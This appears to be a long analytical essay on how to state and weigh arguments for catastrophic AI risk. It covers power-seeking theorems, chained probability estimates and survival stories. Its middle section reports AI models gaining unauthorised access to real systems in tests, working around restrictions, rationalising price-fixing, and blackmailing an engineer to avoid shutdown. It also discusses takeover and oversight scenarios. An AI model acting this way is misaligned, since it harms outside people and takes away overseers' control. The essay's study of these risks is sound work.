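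This defends the catastrophic claim for a narrower class of agents, so Bensinger then has to show that early AGIs will belong to that class. The argument requires developers to fail even at instilling the part of morality that an AI would need in order to do ambitious things without destroying the world. Bensinger helpfully states this claim separately. But it is much harder to establish than the claims that AI won't share human values if nobody tries to instil them, or that developers can't instil all human values in their first attempts, which are both fairly easy to believe. The premise also leaves out an AI that values human survival a little but not enough, which might be just as dangerous.

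Linch's reply depends on the difference in power. Near the end of the essay, Linch writes that AI systems need only be very capable, want things "slightly different from what we want", and act on what they want. The green-tea system shows how this could be right. Suppose it counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million points, and each extra cup of tea that people drink as a gain of one. While the system is weak, nothing it can do will produce a million extra cups, so it leaves people alone. If it becomes powerful enough to reorganise the world around tea, it gains more than it loses by taking over, and its quirk leads to rapid swamping even though its values haven't changed.

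The arithmetic works only if the points keep adding up. If each cup counts for a little less than the one before, the total may level off at ten thousand, and then no amount of power would make a takeover worthwhile. The arithmetic also fails if the system treats taking over as forbidden whatever the gain, as most people treat murder. So Linch still has to show that the goals of real AI systems will lack such limits.

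The argument can also be tested on people, who already differ from one another in their values. AI Impacts suggests that an imperfectly trained AI might still fall well within the range of human variation. If a slight difference in values plus a huge advantage in power is enough for catastrophe, then giving that advantage to almost any human would be catastrophic too. Some people accept this. Grace and Young include a separate argument that people who agree on policy today might, with far more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. A writer who doesn't accept it needs to explain why small differences between a person and an AI matter more than small differences between two people.

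*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives both replies some support. It uses a formal model of decisions to conclude that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. The claim may not predict much, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. But it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, the kind Bensinger and Linch have in mind. The argument then depends more on the capability premise. A writer who relies on near-absolute power to explain why the AI would turn on people can't defend that premise by pointing to AI that is merely better than people at most jobs.

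### What the behaviour of AI systems adds

Whether AI agents will be misaligned in the strong sense is partly an empirical question. Thorstad goes through some of the usual examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. In real experiments, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head, and an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests.

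Thorstad replies that the real examples mostly involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was "far from the best" even then, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies, and when Thorstad suggested the tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

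Newer models understand instructions much better than GPT-4o did, which would strengthen Thorstad's case if the dispute were only about understanding. But a model may give a good answer about an atrocity and still behave badly during a long task. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic says that its model Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a business test, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

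The assessment is mainly about four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept stating that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of it the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The model was able to understand its situation but did not act on that understanding. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

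Two reports followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions on real websites and other systems. These had minimal impact, and the company considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

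All this is good evidence for Goal Pursuit. In the September case, Mythos 5 looked for money and login details because they would help with the next step of its task. But none of it is evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, of coordination between agents or of attempts to evade oversight. In later experiments Mythos 5 stopped once researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, although weaker hints did not change its behaviour much. The tests also ran without the safeguards that protect released models.

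The narrowness of the goals shouldn't reassure sceptics too much. Russell's imaginary cancer researcher also has no goal beyond its assigned task. It is dangerous because it will accept harm in pursuing that task, and the real models accepted some harm too. Models also don't always keep to the task in tests. Anthropic has described scenarios in which a model acted against the user's instructions on a motivation of its own, such as protecting another model.

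Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Teaching Claude Why*. It is better evidence than a chatbot's answer because they measured what models did. The older Claude models they studied sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on examples that also showed good reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3 per cent.

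The researchers then trained the model instead on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. So some alignment training carries over to situations unlike the training, which contradicts many arguments for the bad-goals premise. Training directly on cases like the test carried over much less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations far from its training.

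Kutasov and colleagues don't think this solves the problem. Their tests cover a limited set of failures, they have no systematic evidence of how the methods will work on more capable models, and they can't rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action in some situation. Anthropic had used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and later models were involved in the September incidents.

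A writer can use this evidence to defend the premise that developers don't yet know how to make sure an agent's goals are safe. The premise that agents will have goals bad enough to lead them to disempower humanity needs a further argument about what will happen as agents become more capable.

### "Powerful", "control" and "goal-directed"

"Powerful" can mean clever, rich in resources, or able to rule over people. Grace and Young object that there are many forms of power and that an advantage in competence may not outweigh all the others. An argument that starts with "powerful AI", meaning very capable AI, and ends with AI that has power over humanity needs a premise connecting the two.

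Mathematics doesn't remove the ambiguity. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that many people take as support for instrumental convergence. They defined the power an agent has in a situation *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

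In a toy case, an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room where it can choose between two end states. If rewards of 3, 2 and 1 are assigned to the three outcomes at random, being off gets the top reward in only two of the six possible assignments, so entering the room is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, under suitable conditions and for most ways of shuffling the rewards, keeping more options open is at least as likely to be best as keeping fewer. They concluded that such agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that the agents would also gather resources at others' expense.

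Thorstad points out that "power" here means only being well placed to get what you want. An agent that wants to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea will seek power in this sense too. The argument for AI risk depends on agents seeking power over people, and the theorems don't show that they will.

Thorstad also has a counterexample to the counting, which replaces the single "off" state with many harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. In the toy case, with ten of these states and two in the room, idleness would be best ten times out of twelve. If that correctly predicts what an agent would do, developers can easily fix the danger by adding such states. If a sensible agent would instead see the ten states as much the same, the number of options doesn't reliably predict its behaviour. Counting options also leaves out how an agent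 learned its values, which one has to know to predict them. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her across, but a decent person doesn't prefer helping just by luck.

The meaning of "control" shifts in a similar way. In one sense, a developer loses control of a system whenever it does something outside its instructions, as Claude did in the 2026 incidents. In another sense, people give up control when they let software make decisions for them. The conclusion usually uses a third sense, in which humanity permanently loses its say over the future. The child-monarch argument that Grace and Young list moves from the second sense to the third. A premise about why people couldn't go back to making the decisions themselves would fill the gap.

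The word "goal-directed" has the same problem. Companies want AI that pursues goals because it is useful, but AI Impacts notes that horses are useful even though they are only weakly goal-directed, and would probably be worth less if they zealously optimised for something. Commercial demand is therefore evidence for AI agents of some kind, but a writer whose argument needs agents that zealously optimise has to argue for that separately.

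### Does the argument apply to corporations?

An objection from Grace and Young can be used to test short arguments for AI risk. Corporations pursue goals, chiefly profit, that differ from human welfare, and they are more competent than any individual. If these facts were enough for an existential catastrophe, corporations should have caused one by now. Any short argument that remains plausible when "corporations" replaces "AI systems" has therefore left something out.

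One reply is that the premises are true of corporations only in a weak sense. A company consists of people, who have ordinary human values, can refuse orders or talk to the press, and will die if the company makes the planet uninhabitable. It also can't decide or act much faster than those people can confer. An AI system might share none of these limits. This is probably the best reply, but it changes the argument. The danger now comes from AI being far more capable than people together with their institutions, and not needing their cooperation, rather than from its being smarter than a person and having different goals. The writer should put this stronger claim in the premise and defend it.

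Another reply is that corporations would be an existential risk if laws, competitors, workers and customers didn't restrain them, and that AI might escape such restraints. But similar restraints might work on AI. Grace and Young suggest that people could keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users, much as they do with companies. AI Impacts adds that the right comparison is between AI systems and people who have the latest technology, including other AI. Someone who gives this reply has to explain why AI systems wouldn't restrain one another, or why people couldn't rely on the ones that were supposed to help.

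Some people instead use the comparison with corporations to argue that AI is dangerous, because corporations already show how badly a capable organisation with the wrong goals can behave. This can be a good introduction for someone who thinks a clever machine would naturally be kind. But it supports a conclusion about serious harm rather than extinction, since humanity has survived corporations so far.

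AI Impacts concludes that whether its argument works is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". The answer depends on how far the goals differ, how goal-directed the systems are and how large their advantage is. A four-line argument can't settle these questions, but its wording can show how much it assumes.

### A checklist for a draft

- Underline "misaligned", "powerful", "control", "agent" and "goal". Replace each with its definition, and rewrite any premise that now looks false.
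- Circle "some", "many", "most" and "all", and make sure that no later line relies on a larger number than an earlier one supports.
- Mark where the draft moves from what would be useful to an AI to what the AI will do, and from there to how far it will go. Each move needs a reason.
- Beside each piece of evidence, note the weakest claim that would explain it. If the premise is stronger than that, weaken the premise or add an argument.
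- Read the draft with "a corporation" in place of "an AI", and then with "a stranger who has slightly different values". If it still seems to prove a catastrophe, find the missing difference and write it in.

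## Putting probabilities on the premises

Hardly anyone is certain of every premise in an argument for AI risk, so even a valid argument leaves most readers unsure of its conclusion. A reader can consistently think that each of five premises is probably true but that they are probably not all true. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three. Putting numbers on the premises makes this clear, but it can also mislead, mainly because people are bad at estimating probabilities one step at a time.

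### The chain rule

To find the probability that several premises are all true, one multiplies:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chain rule gives the probability that all the premises are true. It multiplies P(A), the probability of the first premise, by P(B given A), the probability of the second if the first is true, and so on, with each later probability conditional on all the earlier premises. The rule holds for any claims. If the argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises together, and may be more probable because it can be true for reasons the argument doesn't mention.

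Carlsmith's six premises show how the rule works. He originally estimated a 65 per cent chance that by 2070 people will be able to build the kind of AI that worries him, which is 650 out of 1,000 possible futures. He then put the chance of strong incentives to build it at 80 per cent. This second figure applies only to the 650 futures in which building it is possible, so 520 remain for the third premise.

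The independence assumption matters because one premise can be evidence for another. Suppose a jar holds jelly beans of a single colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that the first bean is blue is one in three. The chance that the first hundred are all blue is also one in three, because if the first is blue, the others must be too. Multiplying a third by itself a hundred times would wrongly give practically zero.

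Premises about AI are also linked, though less tightly. If unsafe systems are much easier to build than safe ones and still look attractive, some companies will probably deploy them. Carlsmith raised his estimate of serious harm for this reason. An earlier premise can also make a later one less likely. For example, once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, governments will be alarmed, and people will have a better chance of stopping the problem before they lose power altogether.

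### What published estimates come to

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment published the views of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, on the same six premises. Carlsmith discusses their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table shows their figures beside his from 2021, with the running product after each premise.

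| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Serious harm from power-seeking | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
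| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded his result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but the note has no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about. Modest increases in the first five premises, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, would be enough to double the result. He also tried low and high guesses for each premise, which gave overall estimates from about 0.1 to 40 per cent, and admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

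These figures also go out of date. If a reader in 2026 regards the first premise as settled, sets it to 100 per cent and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, the overall probability rises to 8 per cent.

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest far lower ones. They mostly accepted that people will build such AI and will find it hard to make safe, but doubted that the consequences would be so bad. Part of the gap concerns the last premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of philosophy and ethics rather than forecasting. He was disinclined to defer to forecasters on it.

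Very different probabilities for the premises can lead to the same overall figure. The four-step argument on the Effective Altruism Forum is accompanied by an example in which four premises at 50 per cent each give 1/16, or about 6 per cent. The argument's author guessed 50, 60, 30 and 70 per cent, which also gives about 6 per cent, though the first figure is for superintelligence within a decade. A critic who assumed that transformative AI will arrive gave a 98 per cent chance that people will build goal-directed superhuman systems, a 7 per cent chance that those systems will have values that would lead to human extinction, and an 83 per cent chance that they will be able to act on those values, which again gives about 6 per cent.

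The same news would change these three estimates by very different amounts. If research convinced the critic that such systems would probably have terrible values, raising that premise from 7 per cent to 70, the total would rise to 57 per cent. Someone who gave all four premises 50 per cent and then raised the one about values to 70 would reach only 9 per cent.

The breakdown is most useful when two people disagree, because it shows which premise they should spend the most time discussing. Carlsmith's three-premise version has probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the same premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. The totals differ by a factor of about 17. The largest part of that, a factor of nearly 5, comes from the claim that unsafe systems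 will go on to disempower humanity. The difficulty of making the AI safe accounts for a factor of 2.7, and whether it will be possible by 2070 accounts for only 1.3.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought that 77 per cent was, if anything, too low, partly because he might have committed the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky coined this name about ten years ago for making almost any event look unlikely by listing many stages on the way to it, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities.

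*Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's first campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, and a 50 per cent chance at each gives less than a 2 per cent chance of passing them all. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance, but he objects to the probabilities for the later stages. If Trump had already passed four stages, Silver's model of the race would have been badly wrong, and there would have been little reason to think that Trump had at best an even chance of passing each of the other two.

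This is a less obvious form of the jelly bean mistake. Silver knew that the probabilities had to be conditional. But people find it hard to revise their whole picture of the world in response to something they are only imagining, so they tend to update too little at each stage. For AI, the risk of this error is greatest when a single belief affects several answers. A person who expects institutions to cope well with new technology will doubt that companies will deploy unsafe systems, and will then doubt that the harm will spread. But if companies did deploy them, institutions would already have coped badly once, so the second doubt should be weaker.

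Another part of the charge is that people avoid extreme probabilities. If an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening and someone divides it into 24 steps, they have to give each step an average of 99.6 per cent to get the right answer. Most people would feel that 95 per cent was already bold, but 24 steps at 95 per cent come to 29 per cent. Answering "50 per cent" to mean "I don't know" is worse still, because the result then depends almost entirely on how many premises the author used. Two premises give 25 per cent, four give 6 per cent and six give less than 2 per cent.

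The last part is that the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. In symbols, for a premise A and a catastrophe D:

P(D) = P(A) × P(D given A) + P(not A) × P(D given not A)

Multiplying the probabilities in a premise list leaves out the chance of catastrophe if a premise is false. If premise A has a 60 per cent chance of being true, and catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance if A is true and a 5 per cent chance if it is false, the list gives 12 per cent, but the total is 14 per cent. Carlsmith says his figure is a lower bound for this reason. He added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises, and in later discussion he doubted that they made up more than half of the risk. Even if they made up half, the total would be only twice his figure.

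Good Judgment asked its forecasters about the fallacy directly. Their overall estimate for all six of Carlsmith's premises being true was 1 per cent, but their median answers to the separate premises multiply to 0.2 per cent. We would expect this gap if people estimate too low when they work in steps. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because multiplying a group's medians doesn't generally give the median of its members' totals. A proper test would compare each forecaster's overall estimate with the product of that forecaster's own answers.

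### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule is valid. The mistakes Yudkowsky describes all lie in choosing the probabilities or interpreting the result, and people who refuse to break a claim into steps make mistakes too. Some events do need many things to happen first, and Carlsmith's main reply is that a direct guess at the overall probability can hide how many things must be true together, just as a very short argument can. He adds that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

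Carlsmith wrote the three-premise version to make the total depend less on the number of steps, and he also restated both versions as reasons why things will be fine. All four versions gave roughly 5 per cent risk and 95 per cent safety. But he had deliberately made the figures consistent, and he conceded that he was by then used to thinking in six premises, so the agreement is not much of a test. It would be better to test this by giving the short and long versions to different people.

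The dispute resurfaced in 2026 over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, named five ways in which humanity might escape and gave each a probability, assuming that the ones before it had failed:

- a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents;
- a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough;
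- a 70 per cent chance that better alignment methods work if ordinary training doesn't;
- a 60 per cent chance that an alarming near miss leads people to shut the AI down;
- a 20 per cent chance that the AI can't defeat humanity anyway.

Disaster requires all five to fail, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because each probability was conditional on the earlier failures. People can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply, and so overestimate how likely a detailed story is.

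Max Harms (2026), an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but argues that saying "given the earlier stages" is not the same as imagining them. The review had appealed to general uncertainty about each of its five stages, which made doom look unlikely. Harms shows that the same approach makes doom look likely if the next century is divided into years. A 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year sounds like a modest guess, but over a hundred years it leaves a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

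I find it hard to fault this point, and the reviewer's two alignment stages show why it matters.

If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem is harder than expected, so better methods are also less likely to work. Lowering their chance of success from 70 to 40 per cent doubles the overall probability to about 5 per cent. If the failures also suggest that the world is careless, and the chance of a shutdown falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the overall probability rises to 9 per cent.

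Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out, such as people losing power gradually, a single rogue system holding humanity hostage while most others behave well, and deliberate misuse. The reviewer had considered misuse separately and given it 8 per cent, three times the 2.6 per cent for misalignment, so quoting 2.6 per cent as the reviewer's whole p(doom) greatly understates it. Even with the smaller figure for misalignment, the reviewer calls the situation dire and urges readers to work on alignment.

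### Four ways to survive

The reviewer's list is made up of hopes, where Carlsmith's is made up of dangers. Cappelen and colleagues turn this change of direction into a method. They describe four "survival stories", each of which makes one of their two premises false. In the first pair, AI never becomes extremely powerful:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
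- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.

In the other pair, it does become extremely powerful but people survive:

- **Alignment:** the goals of AI systems keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is safe as long as at least one of the four stories comes true. The paper compares them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. The probability of doom is the chance that the first story fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the probability of doom is about 6 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent.

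The paper uses several imaginary people as examples. The percentages below are the chances each person gives each story of succeeding if the earlier ones have failed.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
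| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

A "hesitant pessimist" gives each story a 5 to 25 per cent chance. The paper puts this person's p(doom) at roughly 24 to 81 per cent, but the lower end should be 32, which is 0.75 to the fourth power. Cappelen and colleagues don't commit to any row, but they conclude that the strong optimist's view is untenable and that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent.

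They answer the strong optimist by challenging each story separately. The recent pace of progress, and the money and talent behind it, count against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though every country and company would gain by continuing to develop AI. Alignment is difficult because AI systems may compete with people for resources, and because people plan to control the systems. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, since small risks add up.

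That last challenge resembles the example Harms uses as a warning. Small yearly risks add up to near-certain disaster only if they stay roughly independent and don't shrink. If people survive a century alongside very powerful AI, that is some evidence that their methods work. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne anticipate part of this reply and answer that new capabilities will keep creating periods in which safety lags behind. They may be right, but multiplying probabilities doesn't establish this claim about future technology.

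### The same sum with a different burden of proof

The arithmetic is the same as for an ordinary premise list. The failures of the four stories form a four-premise argument for doom: science won't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity won't ban it, its goals won't keep it from destroying us, and nobody will reliably detect and disable it. At 50 per cent each, these premises give the same 1/16 as the forum post.

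*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes an approach that starts by assuming powerful AI will destroy humanity, then looks for outcomes in which something saves it. This shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who have to say how they expect humanity to survive and may find that the hopeful stories are speculative too. Eli Lifland had already complained, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that Carlsmith's report was framed around avoiding catastrophe when it could have asked how humanity reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thought the framing pushed risk estimates down.

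However, a starting assumption is not evidence, and the arithmetic supports the pessimist less than the framing suggests. An optimist needs to give each story an average success rate of only about 53 per cent to get p(doom) below 5 per cent, and 68 per cent to get it below 1 per cent. To reach 50 per cent, a pessimist has to give each story about an 84 per cent chance of failing. Adding stories also lowers p(doom), just as adding premises does. Bentham's Bulldog divided alignment into two stories, making five in total, and if each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, p(doom) is about 3 per cent.

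In a commentary on the paper, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung takes the more even-handed view that neither side should be treated as the default. He also points out that the new method overestimates the risk if it leaves out a way of surviving. For example, many superhuman AI systems might exist, a lot of them misaligned, but none could take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a limiting case of oversight, but people in this future may not oversee anything. Neither that label nor an extra story called "everything else" helps if nobody thought about this future when choosing the probability.

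Dung proposes using both methods. A premise list misses some routes to disaster and so gives a lower bound on the probability of disaster, while survival stories miss some routes to safety and so give an upper bound. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong. This is a good check, but both bounds depend on the probabilities assigned, and a person who fails to condition properly can produce a "lower bound" that is too high or an "upper bound" that is too low.

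Survival stories are also useful to people writing about policy, because each one suggests a different response. A person who relies on oversight will want better tools for detecting dangerous systems. A person who relies on a ban may be uncomfortable to notice that a serious accident could make one more likely, and that safety work that prevents small accidents could therefore make one less likely. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use accidents to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

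### When to print a number, and how to word it

A four-line argument for the general public probably shouldn't have a probability on each line. Readers who give it only a minute won't estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, and arguing about whether premise 3 is 40 or 60 per cent likely distracts from the reasons for believing it. A single probability for the conclusion is more useful, because "AI could kill everyone" is compatible with both odds of one in a million and near-certainty. Carlsmith gives numbers mainly because phrases such as "significant risk" are unclear in the same way.

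Probabilities for each premise belong in the longer list, for readers who want to find out where they disagree. An author who would be inventing figures to look rigorous should leave them out of both the list and the short argument.

A number needs enough words around it to show what it is a probability of. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart of well-known people's figures, warns that they differ in their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom. An author could write:

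> I think there is roughly a 1 in 10 chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity by 2100, if governments do no more than they are doing now. I could be persuaded of anything from 1 in 50 to 1 in 3. My biggest doubt is whether developers will learn to make AI's goals safe.

This states whose estimate it is, along with the outcome, date, condition and range, all of which are missing from "Scientists say there is a 10 per cent risk of doom".

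Authors most often leave out the condition about what people will do. Harms calls "We might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low" a bad take, which shows why it is a mistake to collapse everything into a single vague number. Such reasoning could also defeat itself, because a reader reassured by the low number may see no need to stop. The reviewer's estimate rises from 2.6 to 7 per cent if one assumes that people do build superintelligent agents and that no near miss leads to a shutdown. A text that asks readers to support a ban should give the risk if there is no ban.

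Round numbers are better than exact ones. If a change of mood can double an estimate of 2.6 per cent, it is better written as "about 1 in 40". For a premise list, each question should spell out its assumption: "Suppose companies have built such AI, and nobody has found a reliable way to make its goals safe. How likely is it that some of it will try to take control?" This is longer than "P(3 given 1 and 2)", but it makes people imagine the situation. The look of the answer boxes also affects the figures people report.

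Authors should write down an overall estimate of the risk before multiplying the premises' probabilities. If the product is much lower than that estimate, they may have treated linked premises as independent, avoided high probabilities, or left out a route to disaster. If it is much higher, they may have overlooked a way to survive. They should find the reason for the difference before publishing, rather than choose the figure they prefer.

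Readers can also supply the probabilities themselves. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents a website that arranges the possible routes to catastrophe as a tree. Visitors set a probability for each route and see how much the total depends on each assumption. Because the tree has many branches, it is less likely than a single list to leave out a route. But visitors still have to estimate each probability as if the earlier steps had already happened, and a website can't easily check that they are doing so.

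## Turning the premises into an explainer or a set of questions and answers

Few newcomers will believe that nobody knows how to make AI's goals safe just because the claim appears in a list of premises. They need reasons, and an explainer has room to give them. But many explainers go wrong by using that room for every other point the author wants to make.

After reviewing earlier introductions to AI risk, Linch (2026) listed six common faults:

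- details the argument doesn't need;
- overly complex analogies;
- replies to objections from insiders' debates, which come across as "shadow-boxing";
- remarks about the debate itself, such as why the author disagrees with Yudkowsky;
- a science-fiction tone, which may once have been accurate but is no longer necessary;
- jargon from AI, from AI safety research or from the rationalist community, an online movement that hosted much of the early discussion.

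Linch tried to avoid these faults in the four-step essay but admits to only partly succeeding. Linch kept some extraneous details because the essay seemed dull without them, sometimes argued against imagined opponents, and used less jargon than many other writers but "far from no jargon".

To explain that people might die as bystanders in a war between AI systems, Linch compares them to the bats that died in the first Gulf War, and many readers will remember only the bats. Near the end, Linch says that the argument doesn't require AI to be "phenomenologically conscious" or "truly thinking". This may help a philosopher, but newcomers will have to look up "phenomenologically" and may wonder whether the argument depends on consciousness after all. Linch also writes that some models are not yet "fully evaluation aware", without explaining that this means they can't always tell when someone is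 testing them.

Older explainers have the same problems. In *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander invents an IQ scale to explain how AI might suddenly overtake people. Rats score 10, chimpanzees 30 and Einstein 200. He warns that IQ doesn't work like this but still builds a timeline on the scale, then replaces it with a second scale on which Einstein scores 100. Readers have to follow both scales to learn that the step from an average person to Einstein may be small. Alexander also suggests that a superintelligence might discover a pattern of buzzes and hums that hypnotises people. He could have cut this example, because his argument doesn't depend on it. He admits that it sounds silly, and a commenter pointed out that a *Doctor Who* story from 1966 has much the same plot.

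Shadow-boxing is harder to avoid, because an objection that one reader is about to raise may seem insulting to another. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) describes a test in which Alexander compared a draft of the FAQ with three essays by other people. In one of these, Lyle Cantor imagines an AI that fills the world with paperclips, then tells readers they are thinking that a clever AI would see how stupid this is. One reader, who had grown up on science fiction, wasn't thinking that, felt patronised and stopped reading. Cantor replied that he had expected the vast majority of readers to raise this objection, but agreed that it was rude to tell people what they were thinking. Linch thinks the ideal essay would answer objections so subtly that readers wouldn't notice, but managed this for only a few.

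Cantor's essay also says that a researcher called Omohundro used "von Neumann's mathematical theory of microeconomics" to analyse AI behaviour. In the comments, a mathematician wrote that "even I hate that sentence", and another reader wondered who Omohundro was and what economics had to do with it. Ordinary words can be just as unhelpful. *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch* announced a question-and-answer site called AISafety.info. In the comments, a volunteer read the site's opening as if they knew nothing about AI. It began by saying that AI systems had grown increasingly capable, and the volunteer asked, "Capable of what? What kind of systems?"

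### An essay controls the order

Duncan Sabien's *Deadly by Default* is an essay of about 8,000 words, written for "a smart high-schooler" and meant to take 25 to 45 minutes to read. It has ten numbered steps and a conclusion. Each step has a claim as its heading and ends by naming an objection it has just answered.

Step 4, for example, is that a superintelligence will need all the available information to do its job. People who want it to stop climate change don't know which facts matter, and anyone who withholds facts will fall behind competitors who don't. Sabien gives these reasons before mentioning the objection that developers could limit what the AI knows. Readers who had thought of that objection have then already seen the reply, and the rest read only an extra sentence or two. This is probably the best solution to shadow-boxing in any of these explainers.

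The order also supports the argument, because an earlier step can answer an objection to a later one. Step 6 is that developers can't install goals directly. They can only select systems that pass their tests, and many very different systems might pass. Step 7 is that a competent AI will avoid doing things that would make people shut it down. Someone who started there might reply that developers could program the AI to obey, without having read the argument against this in step 6. But a reader who only doubts that AI could defeat humanity has to get through nine steps to reach the answer, and a reader who rejects step 3 may see no reason to continue.

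Headings that state their claim help readers who skim. Most of Sabien's do, but "Humans are a part of reality" gives little hint that the step is about AI learning to predict and influence people. The later steps also mention "terminal" and "instrumental" goals without defining the terms, which will confuse some high-schoolers.

In a postscript, Sabien admits that none of the ten points is fully argued, and asks readers not to assume that a claim is false because they found a flaw in the summary. The request is logically fair, but readers can judge only the reasons they are given. A link to the fuller argument at each step would help them more than a warning at the end.

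### Questions let readers start with their own doubts

Alexander's FAQ is more like an essay than it looks, because many of its answers don't make sense by themselves. Question 5 asks whether there are easy ways to remove the danger, and the questions under it cover several: switching the AI off, testing it while it is weak, giving it rules, and telling it to work out what people want. The failure of each suggestion leads to the next, which makes readers feel that they are taking part. But someone who skipped question 4.1 won't understand why 5.1 is about "the superintelligence working on calculating digits of pi". Readers therefore can't always start with the question that matches their own doubt.

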